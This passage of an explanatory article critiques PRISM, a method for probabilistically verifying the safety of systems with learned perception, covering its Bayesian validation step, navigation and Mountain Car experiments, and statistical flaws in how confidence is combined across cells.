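The third step, validation, needs data from drives in the new environment where the true states are known. For this step, the method switches to Bayesian statistics, which assign probabilities to unknown quantities and update them with data. It starts by treating every possible set of estimate probabilities for a cell as equally likely. In the paper's example, a cell has 11 possible estimates, and the new data contain 28 observations of it, with counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7 for four of the estimates and 0 for the rest. Adding one to each count gives the updated distribution over these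 sets. The method then draws many random sets from this distribution, and the share that lies inside the old intervals is the cell's conformance confidence.

Let 1 − γ be the probability that the whole new system lies inside the model. The second guarantee is then:

with confidence 1 − γ, a drive in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

The original confidence 1 − α no longer appears, because the new data are compared directly with the intervals, whether or not those intervals were right for the old environment. "Confidence" in the first guarantee describes how often the method succeeds over repeated data sets, but in the second it is a degree of belief that depends on the starting assumption. That assumption matters in the example, where the seven estimates that never occurred still get 18% of the probability between them, on average.

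Wider intervals include more environments, which raises the conformance confidence, but they also allow worse probabilities, which lowers the level of safety PRISM can prove.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment simulates an agent moving through a 12-by-12-unit square towards a goal whose position it can only estimate. The agent must get within 2 units of the goal in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The group divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With α = 0.05, the proved probability of success ranged from 69% for the farthest starting point to 84% for the nearest.

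The proved probability depended heavily on tile size. In a separate test, it rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 69.5% at 0.75 and 99.98% at 0.5. The paper doesn't explain why the probabilities in the main experiment are so much lower, even though it also used tiles 0.5 units wide. With large tiles, the calculation allows for many movements that the agent never makes, so a low probability may come from the model rather than the agent's behavior.

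For validation, the group recorded 1,000 runs in each of several environments. Four data sets came from the original environment, and their conformance confidence ranged from 65% to 78%. In ten other environments, the estimates of the goal's position were shifted by 2.45 to 3 units. Conformance confidence was 0 in all ten, and the agent reached its goal in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. Any confidence threshold between 0 and 65% separates all four original data sets from the ten shifted environments.

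These were easy cases because a shift of 2.45 units is larger than the goal's radius, so the agent was heading for a point outside the goal. Peper's group labelled an environment as different only if its measured success rate was clearly incompatible with the range PRISM had computed. They left out all shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they could not label them conclusively. A developer is most likely to need help with those smaller shifts, and the results do not show how the method handles them.

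The second experiment used Mountain Car with 100 noisy images in each of 1,008 cells. The paper reports a 99.91% probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps for two starting states. In one, the car starts 0.25 units from the goal at its top speed of 0.07 units per step, so it needs only about four steps. The proof does not cover the difficult part of the task, which is building up momentum.

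### From single cells to the whole system

The second guarantee requires the estimate probabilities in every cell to lie inside their intervals at the same time. In their experiments, Peper and colleagues instead report the median confidence over all cells, because some cells have very few observations and therefore very low confidence. The median works well for telling environments apart, but it is much too high to use as the confidence in a safety proof, because half the cells may have lower confidence and the vehicle may pass through any of them.

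The lowest confidence of any cell, which the paper calls the conservative choice, is too high for the whole system. The method updates each cell separately, so the probability that all cells conform is the product of their individual probabilities. Ten cells with a confidence of 78% each give a joint confidence of about 8%, and the model of the square has 576 cells. With the published intervals and amounts of data, 1 − γ for the whole system would be close to zero even in the original environment.

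The first guarantee has a similar problem, because the published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates in one cell but not among the cells. At α = 0.05, the intervals could be wrong in up to 29 of the 576 cells on average, although this type of interval is usually wider than necessary. Dividing α among the cells as well would fix this, but it would widen the intervals and lower the proved level of safety.

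A low conformance confidence does not mean the new environment is dangerous. If perception became perfect there, the probability of a correct estimate would be 100%, which lies outside an interval of, say, 30% to 50%. The method would reject the environment even though the vehicle would be safer there, and the engineer would have to build and verify a new model from the new data.

The method also treats the validation images as independent, so it counts 1,000 images from one foggy morning as 1,000 pieces of evidence, even though they are closer to one.

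Peper's group says the most obvious limitation is the growing size of the models, and also considers it inefficient to check each cell separately. They plan to apply the method to drone racing and aircraft landing. The racing drone from the earlier contract study has a 12-dimensional state, so a grid with only ten cells along each dimension would have a trillion cells to fill with labelled images.
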